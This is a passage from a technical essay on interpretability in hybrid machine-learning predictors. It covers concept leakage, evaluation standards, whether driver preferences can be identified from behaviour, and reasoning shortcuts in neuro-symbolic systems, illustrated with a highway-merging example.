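One can also check which part of the input a concept score depends on. A score for wing colour should depend on the part of the photograph that shows the wing. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt reported that the concepts corresponded to nothing meaningful in the input. They used after-the-fact explanation methods, which are themselves open to doubt, so some of the mismatch could come from the methods. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez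 report that leakage makes concept predictions less accurate and corrections to them less effective. They attribute leakage partly to concept lists that are too short for the task.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) gives the strictest definition, which requires each component to encode all the information about its concept and nothing else. Ordinary training enforces only the first part of this requirement, so a component for "red wing" could in the worst case encode the entire photograph, as long as one could still read the wing colour from it. The paper therefore adds a penalty that pulls the component towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. If every red-winged bird gets a value near 3, those values can carry little other information.

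When the concepts don't fully determine the answer, this penalty lowers accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues don't count that as a fault, because the lost accuracy depended on information that the concepts don't cover.

The predictor in the lorry example fails this test. If Anna wants to drive at 30 m/s, the "desired speed" it gives her shouldn't depend on whether a lorry is behind her, but it does. A planner that treated the 33 as her lasting preference would wrongly predict that she would keep driving fast after the lorry turned off.

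The 33 could still be correct if "desired speed" means the speed Anna wants in the present scene, with a lorry behind her, rather than the speed she would choose on an empty road. A strict test of the label therefore needs a strict definition of the concept, and for preferences it also needs a true value that nobody has recorded. Even if every concept were pure, a sum of 112 of them would still be hard to follow.

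### Corrections that work

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers have gone too far in opposing leakage. He judges these models by three measurable properties: how accurate their predictions are, how accurate their concepts are, and whether predictions improve when a person replaces estimated concepts with correct ones. He values the last property, called intervenability, because it tests whether the model uses its concepts as an expert would.

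He also objects to how his opponents use the word "interpretable". They say that leakage makes a model uninterpretable, but often without saying how to measure the loss of interpretability. He argues that such claims are unfalsifiable.

To support this argument, Espinosa Zarlenga compares two bird classifiers that use only 22 of the 112 concepts. One has a strict bottleneck. The other is leaky: it adds 500 unnamed values alongside the 22 concepts, through which extra information can pass. The leaky classifier's training also penalises the errors it makes when all 22 concepts have their correct values. Both classifiers score about 0.94 AUC on the concepts. For each species, he lists the five values with the largest weights in each classifier. On average, the two lists share 4.3 of the five, which is not significantly different from the 4.5 shared by two strict classifiers that started from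 different random weights. Without the added training penalty, the overlap falls to 2.0. He asks why the leaky classifier isn't interpretable if the strict one is.

A list of the five largest weights may miss the important difference between the leaky and strict classifiers, though. The leaky one identifies 73% of the birds correctly and the strict one 48%. Since their concept scores are nearly equal, most of the 25-point gap presumably comes from information outside the 22 concepts. Hundreds of small contributions can change a prediction even if none is large enough to make the list.

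The charge of unfalsifiability also fits some critics better than others. Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial task in which they knew how much each concept should matter. The leaky model's weights overstated one concept's importance, so anyone relying on them to understand the model would make a definite error. Almudévar and colleagues report several measures, including how closely the internal values match the concept labels and whether each component captures at most one concept. Experiments could have contradicted their claims on any of these measures. Their further claim that "purer" means "more interpretable" does depend on accepting purity as the definition of interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga is right that "interpretable" needs a measure, but some of his opponents had already supplied one.

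The predictor in the lorry example also fails his test. Suppose an engineer learns that Anna wants to drive at 30 and enters that number. The forecast changes from 33 and 30 to 31 and 29, so entering the correct number has made it worse.

But the predictor could pass while still using what it has learned about lorries. Another version could return the correct desired speed of 30 and also apply an unnamed adjustment that, when a lorry is close behind Anna, adds 2 m/s to her predicted speed and 1 m/s to Ben's. Its forecast is again 33 and 30. If the network wrongly estimates her desired speed as 27, the forecast drops to 31 and 29, and entering 30 restores it. This is roughly what Espinosa Zarlenga means by benign leakage, in which the extra information makes up for what the concepts omit and stays intact when a concept is corrected.

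Almudévar and colleagues propose a similar component as future work, which would hold the extra information so that the named ones can stay pure, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. They could agree that "desired speed: 30" is a good intermediate quantity and still disagree about the predictor as a whole, because the 30 alone doesn't explain why Anna's forecast is 33. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that any model with an incomplete list of concepts has this limitation, including a strict one. That seems wrong, because a strict model can fully explain its own prediction, though it may not be able to explain why the true answer is different.

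Intervenability also doesn't seem to guarantee that units predict their concepts well when left uncorrected. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network to respond well to corrections without training its units to match concept labels, and their average AUC for the concepts was only about 0.81. This is a reason to measure concept accuracy separately, as he does.

### People who do the job better

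Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human. If that is the definition, the best evidence comes from watching humans. (Finale Doshi-Velez also co-wrote the papers with Mahinpei and Havasi, so a person can hold this view and worry about leakage too.)

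Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, so a good test score doesn't settle whether the car is safe. They say people don't need explanations when the task is well understood and the system has a long record of working, as in aircraft collision avoidance.

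They describe three levels of evidence:

- In an *application-grounded* evaluation, experts do the real task. For the merging predictor, engineers might look for faults with and without access to the inferred preferences.
- In a *human-grounded* evaluation, people do a simplified task. They might predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change to get a different output.
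- A *functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers use a proxy, such as the number of terms in a formula, ideally after someone has shown that it tracks what people can understand.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the evaluation should match the claim. The AUC scores, weight lists and intervention curves in the dispute over leakage are all proxies. A claim that readable preferences help engineers verify a driving system should be tested with engineers, or at least with people doing a closely related task.

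Simulatability can also be tested by experiment. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and about its behaviour as one variable changed, and noted that no standard protocol existed for either. For Anna and Ben, one could ask how much Ben's predicted speed changes if Anna's desired speed rises from 30 to 36 m/s. The correct answer is a rise of 2 m/s. A person could answer every question of this kind correctly and still believe, because the predictor returned 33, that Anna wants to drive at that speed.

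An application-grounded study might reveal the mistake, since engineers with access to video could notice that "desired speed" jumps whenever a lorry appears. But a plausible number might instead reassure them, so that they notice the lorry's effect less often than colleagues who see only the forecast. We can't tell from the predictor's structure which is more likely. Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard is therefore the most direct one available, but it is also the most expensive, and the results may not carry over to other users, tasks or displays.

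The choice of task also matters. One experiment they suggest is to show people two explanations and ask which is better. Lipton warns that designers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading ones. Such explanations would score well in this experiment.

### Examining an ordinary network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how the internal parts of a trained network produce its output. If they succeed, a network may not need a named bottleneck, and they might find the unforeseen failures that worry Barez and colleagues. Lipton pointed out another advantage in 2016: explaining a model after training does not change its accuracy. He added that people are interpretable only through such after-the-fact explanations, because how we explain a decision may differ from how we made it.

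A common tool in mechanistic interpretability is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers look for features that respond to a single concept. They can then strengthen or weaken a feature, which is called steering, and check whether the output changes as they expected. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks this work shares a goal with his own field. He says researchers in mechanistic interpretability accept that a network will mix concepts with other information, and try to locate each concept within the mixture.

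An ordinary network that predicted 33 and 30 directly would have no "desired speed" to misread. Someone examining it might find a feature that becomes active when a lorry is close behind, switch it off and see Anna's predicted speed fall to 31. That would reveal what the designers of the utility formula left out. But the examiner might also find nothing recognisable, and a name given to a feature after training is still a guess. The "lorry" feature, for example, could respond to any vehicle that is too close. A fair test would be to predict what switching it off will do in new scenes, including some with a small car behind Anna.

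Rudin objects to after-the-fact explanations in general. She argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary, and that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But the approximation could have used race where COMPAS used age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

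This is a strong objection to methods that imitate a network's outputs with a simpler model. It has less force against steering, because changing a feature inside the network and seeing the output change gives evidence about the network itself. But that evidence covers only the changed part, and an auditor might need to know about the rest. Researchers could use the same tools on the network inside a hybrid predictor to look for whatever makes the desired speed jump to 33.

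### The facts in dispute

Part of this disagreement is about what people need. An accident investigator and an engineer who wants the best possible forecast could reasonably prefer different definitions. But the disagreement also turns on questions of fact:

- Can anyone recover drivers' preferences from their behaviour? Tests of purity and correction need a true value for comparison. If many sets of preferences explain the same driving equally well, the 33 may be an arbitrary choice among them.
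- When a network trains only on final answers, do its symbols come to mean what their labels say? If they don't, a person can follow the calculation perfectly and still misunderstand it.
- Does the prediction depend only on the named quantities? Almudévar and colleagues want a model that ensures this, while Espinosa Zarlenga would allow other information through under certain conditions.
- Does correcting a named quantity improve the prediction? Espinosa Zarlenga's case for benign leakage depends on this.
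- How much accuracy do named quantities cost? Rudin and colleagues see no evidence of a general trade-off. Almudévar and colleagues accept a loss when the concepts are incomplete, and Espinosa Zarlenga thinks a large loss would make these models impractical.
- Do people find more errors when they can see named quantities? Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard calls for experiments on this, and the fairest comparison would give the people with an ordinary network good tools for examining it.

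## Whether preferences can be recovered from behaviour

If Anna merges at 31 m/s ahead of Ben at 29 m/s, a recording of their speeds doesn't show how fast either of them wanted to go. A hybrid predictor has to infer their preferred speeds from their driving, and training rewards any estimates from which the solver computes the observed speeds. Preferences are *identifiable* if only one set of them fits the data. If several sets fit, a low prediction error doesn't show which one the drivers have.

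### Different wishes, same speeds

The game with one speed per driver already has this problem. Keep *k*, the weight on the shared wish, at 1 and *d*, the speed difference both drivers want, at 3. Setting the slope of the potential to zero at the observed speeds of 31 and 29 ties each desired speed *v* to its weight *w*:

*v*1 = 31 − 1/*w*1,  *v*2 = 29 + 1/*w*2.

Whatever positive weights we choose, some pair of desired speeds fits perfectly. The table gives both drivers the same weight.

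| Weight on own speed | Anna's desired speed | Ben's desired speed | Predicted speeds | Prediction for Anna without Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.5 | 29.5 | 31 and 29 | 30.5 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 31 and 29 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 31 | 31 and 29 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 39 | 31 and 29 | 21 |

The recording fits two sets of preferences equally well. If the weights are 1, both drivers want to go at 30 m/s, and each gives up 1 m/s to open the gap. If the weights are 0.5, Ben wants to go 2 m/s faster than Anna, but both care less about their own speed and each gives up 2 m/s.

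The choice between the two stories matters when the situation changes, because they then predict different speeds for Anna. If Ben's car disappears, the first story predicts that she will drive at 30 m/s and the second predicts 29 m/s. If we set Ben's desired speed to zero, as in Geiger and Straehle's emergency test, the first predicts 21 m/s and the second predicts 18.6 m/s.

Recording more drivers doesn't help, because each new pair adds two observed speeds and two unknown desired speeds. Even if all drivers on the slip road share one weight and all drivers on the motorway share another, a thousand pairs give 2,000 observed speeds for 2,002 unknowns.

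Geiger and Straehle prove a result of this kind for a game with two pedestrians whose straight paths cross at right angles. Each pedestrian chooses a constant walking speed, wants to avoid a collision, and has a desired speed and a weight on it. They show in Proposition 2 that these four parameters, two per pedestrian, are not identifiable in general because, as we have just seen, no smooth one-to-one map with a smooth inverse exists between four parameters and two observed speeds. If the weights are fixed, however, the desired speeds are identifiable, provided the equilibrium lies inside its subspace. They prove this by setting the slope of the potential to zero and solving for the desired speeds, as we did above.

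They offer no such result for the merging game they fitted to real drivers, and they call the question difficult in general. A merging scene contains seven seconds of positions instead of two speeds, so counting unknowns doesn't rule out a unique answer. But many of those positions may carry the same information, so the count doesn't show that a unique answer exists.

### Rewards that lead to the same choices

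Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied the same problem for a single agent. They observe the agent's policy, meaning what it does in each state, and try to infer its reward function, which assigns a number to each step from one state to the next. The agent's objective is the sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified changes to a reward function that never change the best policy. One is to multiply all rewards by a positive number. Another is to add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where Φ is any function of the state. The added terms cancel along any route, except for one that depends only on where the agent starts.

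Suppose Anna can drive home by the motorway or by the coast road, and γ is 0.9. We set Φ to 20 on the coast road and 0 everywhere else.

| | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to motorway | 0 | 0 |
| Motorway to home | 10 | 10 |
| Start to coast road | 0 | 18 |
| Coast road to home | 8 | −12 |
| **Discounted total, motorway** | 9 | 9 |
| **Discounted total, coast road** | 7.2 | 7.2 |

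Anna takes the motorway under both reward functions, but someone reading the altered one would conclude that she loves reaching the coast road and hates driving home from it. Ng and colleagues also proved that, after any other kind of change, the best policy under the altered function can be worse under the original, unless one assumes more about the environment.

This ambiguity does no harm if one only wants to predict Anna's route home. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity matters only when the reward functions that fit the data lead to different answers to the question one cares about. They worked out which reward functions fit when a learner has unlimited data of various kinds. More reward functions fit the behaviour of an agent that always acts optimally than that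 of one that makes random errors of a known form, because the frequency of the errors reveals how strongly the agent prefers one option to another. If a driver never takes the coast road, we can infer that she prefers the motorway, but not by how much.

Skalse and colleagues also found that a small change in the environment can make harmless ambiguity in the learned reward harmful. Suppose braking on a wet road leads to a skid half the time. A driver who assigns −4 to a skid and 0 to a clean stop expects −2 from braking, as does a driver who assigns −1 to a skid and −3 to a clean stop, so they behave alike on this road. On a dry road, where only one stop in ten ends in a skid, the first driver expects −0.4 from braking and the second −2.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of data, the learned reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the new environment responds differently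 to the agent's actions. The theorem assumes that rewards may depend on an action's outcome, as they do here.

Geiger and Straehle's utility formula rules out most of these alterations because it has a few named terms instead of a free number for every step. This is an advantage of writing the formula by hand. But they argue for using preferences partly on the grounds that preferences carry over to situations absent from the data, and any remaining ambiguity is most harmful in those situations.

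### Drivers who don't play the equilibrium

So far we have assumed that we know how drivers turn their preferences into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases. An observer who sees only the behaviour has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

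Every reward function then fits every behaviour, because some planner connects them. At least three absurd explanations always work:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces their behaviour regardless of what they want.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the largest immediate reward.
- The person has the opposite of that reward function and always takes the smallest immediate reward.

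Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't let us dismiss these explanations as contrived. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and all three programs are about as short as possible, since each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length. "Anna wants to avoid a crash and chooses well" is therefore about as simple as "Anna wants to crash and always chooses the worst way to do it."

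They also claim that the explanation we would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. This is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out how much detail a full account of human bias would need. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, a notion nobody has fully defined.

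Every working predictor assumes more about people than this observer does. Geiger and Straehle assume that drivers reach a local equilibrium, which excludes the Anna who wants to crash. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument shows that the recordings could not have excluded her without such an assumption. They call these assumptions normative and point out that people must share some of them, since we often agree about what someone else wants.

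Assuming too much rationality can also lead to wrong inferences about preferences. Suppose Anna and Ben both want to drive at 30 m/s and all weights are 1, but Anna takes no notice of Ben. She drives at 30, and Ben's best response is 28.5. A predictor that is given the weights and assumes an equilibrium will correctly infer that Ben wants to drive at 30, but wrongly infer that Anna wants to drive at 28.5, because it treats her as having sped up by 1.5 m/s for Ben's sake. Its forecast for the two of them is perfect, and only one set of desired speeds fits their behaviour. But it would predict that Anna drives at 28.5 on an empty road, when she would actually drive at 30.

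*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly how far an agent can depart from the standard models of behaviour before those models lead to wrong conclusions about its rewards. A follow-up by the same authors, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that a very mild departure can cause a very large error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that nobody can realistically remove both of the problems in its title completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Two cars on one slip road may be about as narrow as real driving gets, but even there, a driver who wasn't looking was enough to produce Anna's 28.5.

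### Errors that can explain anything

A natural remedy is to let the model's agents make mistakes, as Ling and colleagues did by using a quantal response equilibrium. In its general form, each agent adds a random error with mean zero to the payoff of every action and picks the action with the highest total. Ling and colleagues used the logit version, which is the most common and assumes a particular distribution of errors.

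The remedy works only if something restricts the errors. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, *American Economic Review*, 2008) proved that the equilibrium can otherwise match any behaviour in any finite game, as long as agents play every action with positive probability. This holds even if the errors for different actions must be independent, or must all have the same distribution.

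Suppose Anna can go or wait and, given what Ben does, gets 3 less utility from going than from waiting, yet she goes in 80% of encounters. The construction leaves the payoff of waiting unchanged and adds an error to the payoff of going that is +4 with probability 0.8 and −16 with probability 0.2. The error's average is 3.2 − 3.2 = 0, as the theory requires. Going looks better, by 1, only when the error is +4, so Anna goes exactly 80% of the time.

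If players with known payoffs could behave in any way, then observing their behaviour can't narrow down payoffs that are unknown. Haile and colleagues conclude that watching players in a single game could reveal nothing about what they want, however many times they play it. They present this as a reason to test the theory with further assumptions, and don't reject it.

Economists have proposed several such assumptions. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) restricts how agents respond to payoffs instead of modelling the errors. One of its conditions is that agents choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, which rules out the Anna who goes 80% of the time. *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, a later paper by Goeree, Holt and colleagues, uses no formula for the errors and predicts a set of outcomes instead of a single one.

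The logit also restricts behaviour, often strongly in games with more than two actions per player. Haile and colleagues warn that it may rule out little in a symmetric game with two players and two actions. The choice between going and waiting has this form, so a logit model may fit such data well because it is flexible. The estimated payoffs depend on an error distribution that researchers usually choose for convenience.

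### When there is more than one equilibrium

Suppose a driver in the go-or-wait game loses *c* from waiting while the other goes, 2*c* from a standoff and, as before, 10 from a near-crash. Suppose also that exactly one driver goes in every recorded encounter, and that each goes half the time. For every *c* between 0 and 10, it is an equilibrium for either driver to go while the other waits, so we can infer almost nothing from the recordings about how much the drivers mind waiting.

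An engineer could get a single value for *c* by assuming that the drivers randomise independently. In the resulting equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 2*c*/(10 + *c*), which equals one half when *c* is about 3.3. But this equilibrium also predicts a near-crash in a quarter of encounters, and the recordings contain none. The engineer would have to look at the two drivers' choices together to notice this mismatch.

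*Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* avoids this mistake by using a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal can coordinate the drivers. The set of correlated equilibria for games like this one has five corners. The method fits the drivers' utilities together with the mixture of corners that best matches the data. But two of the corners are "Anna goes, Ben waits" and the reverse, whatever the utilities are. If the drivers always take turns, a mixture of those two corners fits the data perfectly, and the data don't determine how much the drivers dislike waiting. As in the results of Skalse and colleagues, the method can estimate how strong people's preferences are only if they sometimes make mistakes.

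The paper's other method assumes that each driver responds, with some randomness, to the other driver's last action. This method uses the utilities only after multiplying them by a number for how rational the driver is, so doubling the utilities and halving that number does not change its predictions.

Geiger and Straehle use a separate module to predict who goes first, which avoids much of the confusion between preferences and the choice of equilibrium but can make the named preferences misleading. If Anna goes first because she is impatient, that module may capture part of her impatience without labelling it, and her named preferences may make her look more patient than she is.

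Even with one equilibrium, assuming exact play can turn a tiny difference in behaviour into a large difference in the conclusion. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, give an example that can be adapted to the slip road. Suppose Ben always goes. If Anna always waits, her payoff from waiting must be at least as high as her payoff from going. If she goes once in a million encounters, the two payoffs must be exactly equal, because a player in an exact equilibrium mixes only equally good actions. No realistic number of recordings can distinguish these two cases, so no method can reliably recover the payoffs that fit. Barbara and colleagues show that the problem becomes solvable if players take every action they ever use with at least some minimum probability, or if the model allows them to fall slightly short of an equilibrium.

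### Fixing the scale and the formula

Designers have several ways to narrow the possibilities. The most modest is to fix a scale, because multiplying every weight in a utility function by the same positive number never changes what an agent does. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) infers players' rewards and rationality together, and proves that a unique answer requires a known scale and further conditions on the game. If the assumed scale is wrong, the method still recovers the relative importance of the features, which is often what one wants to know. But fixing the scale removes only that ambiguity. When we fixed it for Anna and Ben by setting *k* = 1, all four rows of the table remained possible.

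A stronger remedy is to restrict the formula itself. Fixing the weights, as in Proposition 2, gives exactly one answer for the desired speeds, which makes them identifiable. But this holds for any weights we fix, and different weights can give different answers. An engineer who sets them to 1 will find that Anna wants 30, while a colleague who sets them to 0.5 will find that she wants 29.

Hand-written limits have a similar weakness. One version of Geiger and Straehle's system keeps the desired speed of the car on the motorway within 4% of its past speed in most cases. If Ben had been driving at 30 m/s, his desired speed would be limited to between about 28.8 and 31.2 m/s. That range excludes the absurd 39 m/s in the last row of the table, but includes both 30 and 31 m/s.

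Adding parameters to a payoff formula lets it describe more kinds of payoffs but makes the parameters harder to determine uniquely from behaviour. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives a condition under which players' behaviour determines the parameters of their payoffs, assuming they follow a quantal response equilibrium. The observed play must supply enough independent equations. Otherwise, the set of parameters that fit is infinite and unbounded. A designer who adds a term for lorries to stop the predictor from misreading Anna's desired speed also adds an unknown weight, and needs data that can determine it.

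### Watching the same driver elsewhere

Data from a different situation can distinguish between preferences that more data of the same kind can't. Suppose we record Anna and Ben again on a shorter slip road, where both want her to be 6 m/s faster than him instead of 3. With weights of 1 and desired speeds of 30, they drive at 32 and 28. With weights of 0.5 and desired speeds of 29 and 31, they drive at 32.2 and 27.8. The two scenes together give four equations for four unknowns, so exact measurements would determine both drivers' weights and desired speeds.

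Real measurements might not distinguish the two explanations when they differ by only 0.2 m/s. That difference moves a car by 1.4 m in seven seconds, while the better of Geiger and Straehle's two main versions was off by about 6 m at the seventh second. An empty road is far more informative, because Anna then drives at her desired speed and the two explanations differ by 1 m/s.

Skalse and colleagues also recommend combining data from several environments, and recent methods do so. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) fits one set of utility parameters so that the observed actions are approximate equilibria across many contexts, each with its own conditions and available actions. This seems the most promising reply, since it allows for imperfect players and uses variation that the designer doesn't have to create.

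Comparing behaviour across contexts to recover preferences assumes that the preferences stay the same. Anna may want to drive faster on the way to work than on a Sunday, and a method that assumes one desired speed for both will return something in between. The errors people make can also change. Haile and colleagues propose tests that vary the game while holding the error distribution fixed, but the experiments they review give mixed support for doing so. In one, a single distribution could explain how behaviour changed with the payoffs. In others, a single distribution did poorly across games, or the best-fitting distribution shifted as players gained experience. Varying the context also cannot rule out the possibility that Anna wants the opposite of what we think and always chooses badly.

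The necessary recordings are also missing for the merging predictor. Geiger and Straehle's own drone footage covers about 600 m of motorway, which a car at 30 m/s crosses in 20 seconds, so it does not show the same driver later on an empty road.

### Reporting a range

The remaining option is to estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit the observed play, as Barbara and colleagues do, and choose among them later, when someone may know more about the application. They note that a payoff of zero for every outcome always belongs to the set, because a player who doesn't care about any outcome has no reason to change what they do. Being in the set is therefore weak evidence that a payoff is the right one.

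An engineer who believes that Anna's weight lies between 0.5 and 2 could report a desired speed between 29 and 30.5. This range is less precise than "30", but narrow enough to show that a predictor returning 90 is wrong. Some conclusions also hold across the whole set. With *k* = 1 and *d* = 3, every positive weight implies that Anna is driving faster than she would like in order to open the gap.

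Even that conclusion depends on knowing *d*. If the drivers actually want no speed difference, the same speeds of 31 and 29 fit weights of 1 and desired speeds of 33 and 27, and Ben's car is slowing Anna down.

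## Whether learned symbols mean what their labels say

In many hybrid predictors, the network maps its input to discrete symbols, such as "pedestrian" or "3", instead of estimating numerical preferences. As with preferences, several mappings can fit the data equally well. A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong mapping that still gives the right final answers in training.

### Parity and sum

Suppose a network takes a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1 and outputs a digit. A system applies this network to two pictures and computes an answer from the two digits. Nobody labels the individual pictures, so training rewards only correct answers. The network can classify the pictures in four ways: correctly, with 0 and 1 swapped, always as 0, or always as 1.

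One possible rule is parity, which is 0 if the digits match and 1 if they differ. Another is the sum.

| Pictures | Swapped reading | True parity | Parity after swap | True sum | Sum after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A network that swaps the two digits still gets the parity right on all four pairs, while one that always outputs the same digit gets the mixed pairs wrong. Two of the four possible readings therefore fit the parity labels, the correct one and the swapped one. If the labels are sums instead, only the correct reading fits. More training data would not rule out the swap under parity, because there are no other pairs.

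This contrast comes from the overview by Marconato and colleagues, which also summarises a general result that Wang and colleagues proved in 2023. The result concerns one network that reads *k* pictures separately and a rule that computes an answer from the *k* symbols. Suppose all the pictures show the same symbol. If different symbols always give different answers, as with the sum, the network's reading errors must disappear as its answers become perfect. They may disappear slowly, because their bound is of the order of the *k*th root of the error in the answers. With two digits, a system that gets 1% of its sums wrong might still misread something like 10% of the digits. If two symbols give the same answer, as 0 and 1 do under parity, the network can get every answer right while misreading every digit.

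### Counting the readings that fit

The sum determines the digits only because the network classifies one picture at a time. A network that processes both pictures together could label a 0 followed by a 1 as a 1 followed by a 0 and still get the sum right.

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) show how to count the ways a network can misread symbols and still give the right answers in training. They consider every mapping from the true symbols to the symbols the network reads, and keep those that give the right answer on every training example. One of these is the correct reading, and the rest are shortcuts.

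Two binary digits form four pairs, and a network that sees both pictures could read each pair as any of the four, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible readings. If only the sum has to be correct, the network must read 00 and 11 correctly but may read 01 and 10 as either of the two, so four readings fit. If only the parity has to be correct, each pair has two acceptable readings, so 16 fit. In general, each group of *n* combinations that give the same answer multiplies the count by *n* to the power *n*. The parity of three digits splits the eight combinations into two groups of four, which allows 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 readings.

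The count depends on the rule, the training examples, the training objective and the network's architecture. Marconato and colleagues tested the effect of architecture by training three kinds of system on all possible combinations of symbols. *DeepProbLog* computes the exact probability of each answer from the probabilities of the symbols, as in the earlier calculation for the stop rule. *Logic Tensor Networks* replace "and" and "or" with arithmetic on degrees of truth. The third kind uses the semantic loss, the training penalty from the first section.

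The comparison used 30 models with nearly perfect answers for each method. On the parity of three bits, all of them had learned a shortcut. On the sum of two ordinary handwritten digits, 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of the models using the semantic loss, and all of the Logic Tensor Networks had learned one. None of the models learned a shortcut when the networks had to process each digit separately.

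### Sums with missing pairs

Reading the digits separately is no longer enough when the training data leave out some combinations. In a second experiment, training included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and no pair mixed even and odd digits. The even digits appeared in these sums:

0 + 6 = 6,  2 + 8 = 10,  4 + 6 = 10,  4 + 8 = 12.

If the network reads a 6 as *r*, it must read 0 as 6 − *r*, 4 as 10 − *r*, 8 as *r* + 2 and 2 as 8 − *r* to get the sums right. These are all digits from 0 to 9 when *r* is from 1 to 6. If *r* is 5, the network gets all the sums right but misreads every even digit, reading 0 as 1, 2 as 3, both 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7.

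The odd digits also have six readings that fit, which makes 36 combinations. The paper's appendix gives 49, but its equations allow only 36. One of the 36 is correct, and 25 misread every digit.

Marconato and colleagues scored predictions of both the sums and the digits with F1, which combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 100. Without further help, the three methods scored between 85 and 99 on the sums but between 0.1 and 0.3 on the digits. Random guessing would have done better on the digits, because a wrong solution to these equations assigns the wrong value to every digit it applies to.

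### Pedestrians and red lights

The stop rule from the first section has the same weakness as digit addition, since it treats red lights and pedestrians alike. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance reusing a network that has learned to label pedestrians as red lights. A new rule lets the ambulance pass red lights in an emergency, so it would drive on with pedestrians in front of it.

The mistake also affects explanations and proofs. For a scene with a pedestrian and a green light, the system would correctly stop but give a red light as the reason. An engineer could validly prove that the car stops whenever the symbol "pedestrian" is on, but the proof would not show that the car stops for people.

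The researchers looked for the problem in BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images with about 16,000 training examples. Each image has four labels for possible actions, such as stopping or turning left, and 21 for concepts such as "road clear". In their rules, 280 combinations of concepts lead to "stop", and this alone allows 280²⁸⁰ readings. The table gives average F1 scores for DeepProbLog, alone and with two kinds of help. The entropy penalty encourages the network to use every value of each concept about equally often.

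| | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on actions alone | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Shortcuts don't account for the whole gap between 39 and 100, because the concepts are hard to recognize even with labels and some annotations were poor, especially those needed to predict left turns. The gap of about 21 points between training with and without concept labels is a better estimate of the shortcuts' effect. Without labels, the system often gave the same concepts for many different scenes that called for the same action. Yet it predicted actions slightly better than the version with labels, so someone comparing the two only on actions would choose the one that recognizes concepts less accurately.

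Marconato and colleagues point out in their overview that shortcuts do no harm if the only goal is accurate answers that obey the rule, as long as the rule and the kind of data stay the same.

### A test suite for shortcuts

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) present *rsbench*, a suite of tasks for studying the problem, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. The tasks include arithmetic, logical puzzles and driving scenes. The suite can also generate new test data and, before any training, count how many interpretations of the symbols fit a task.

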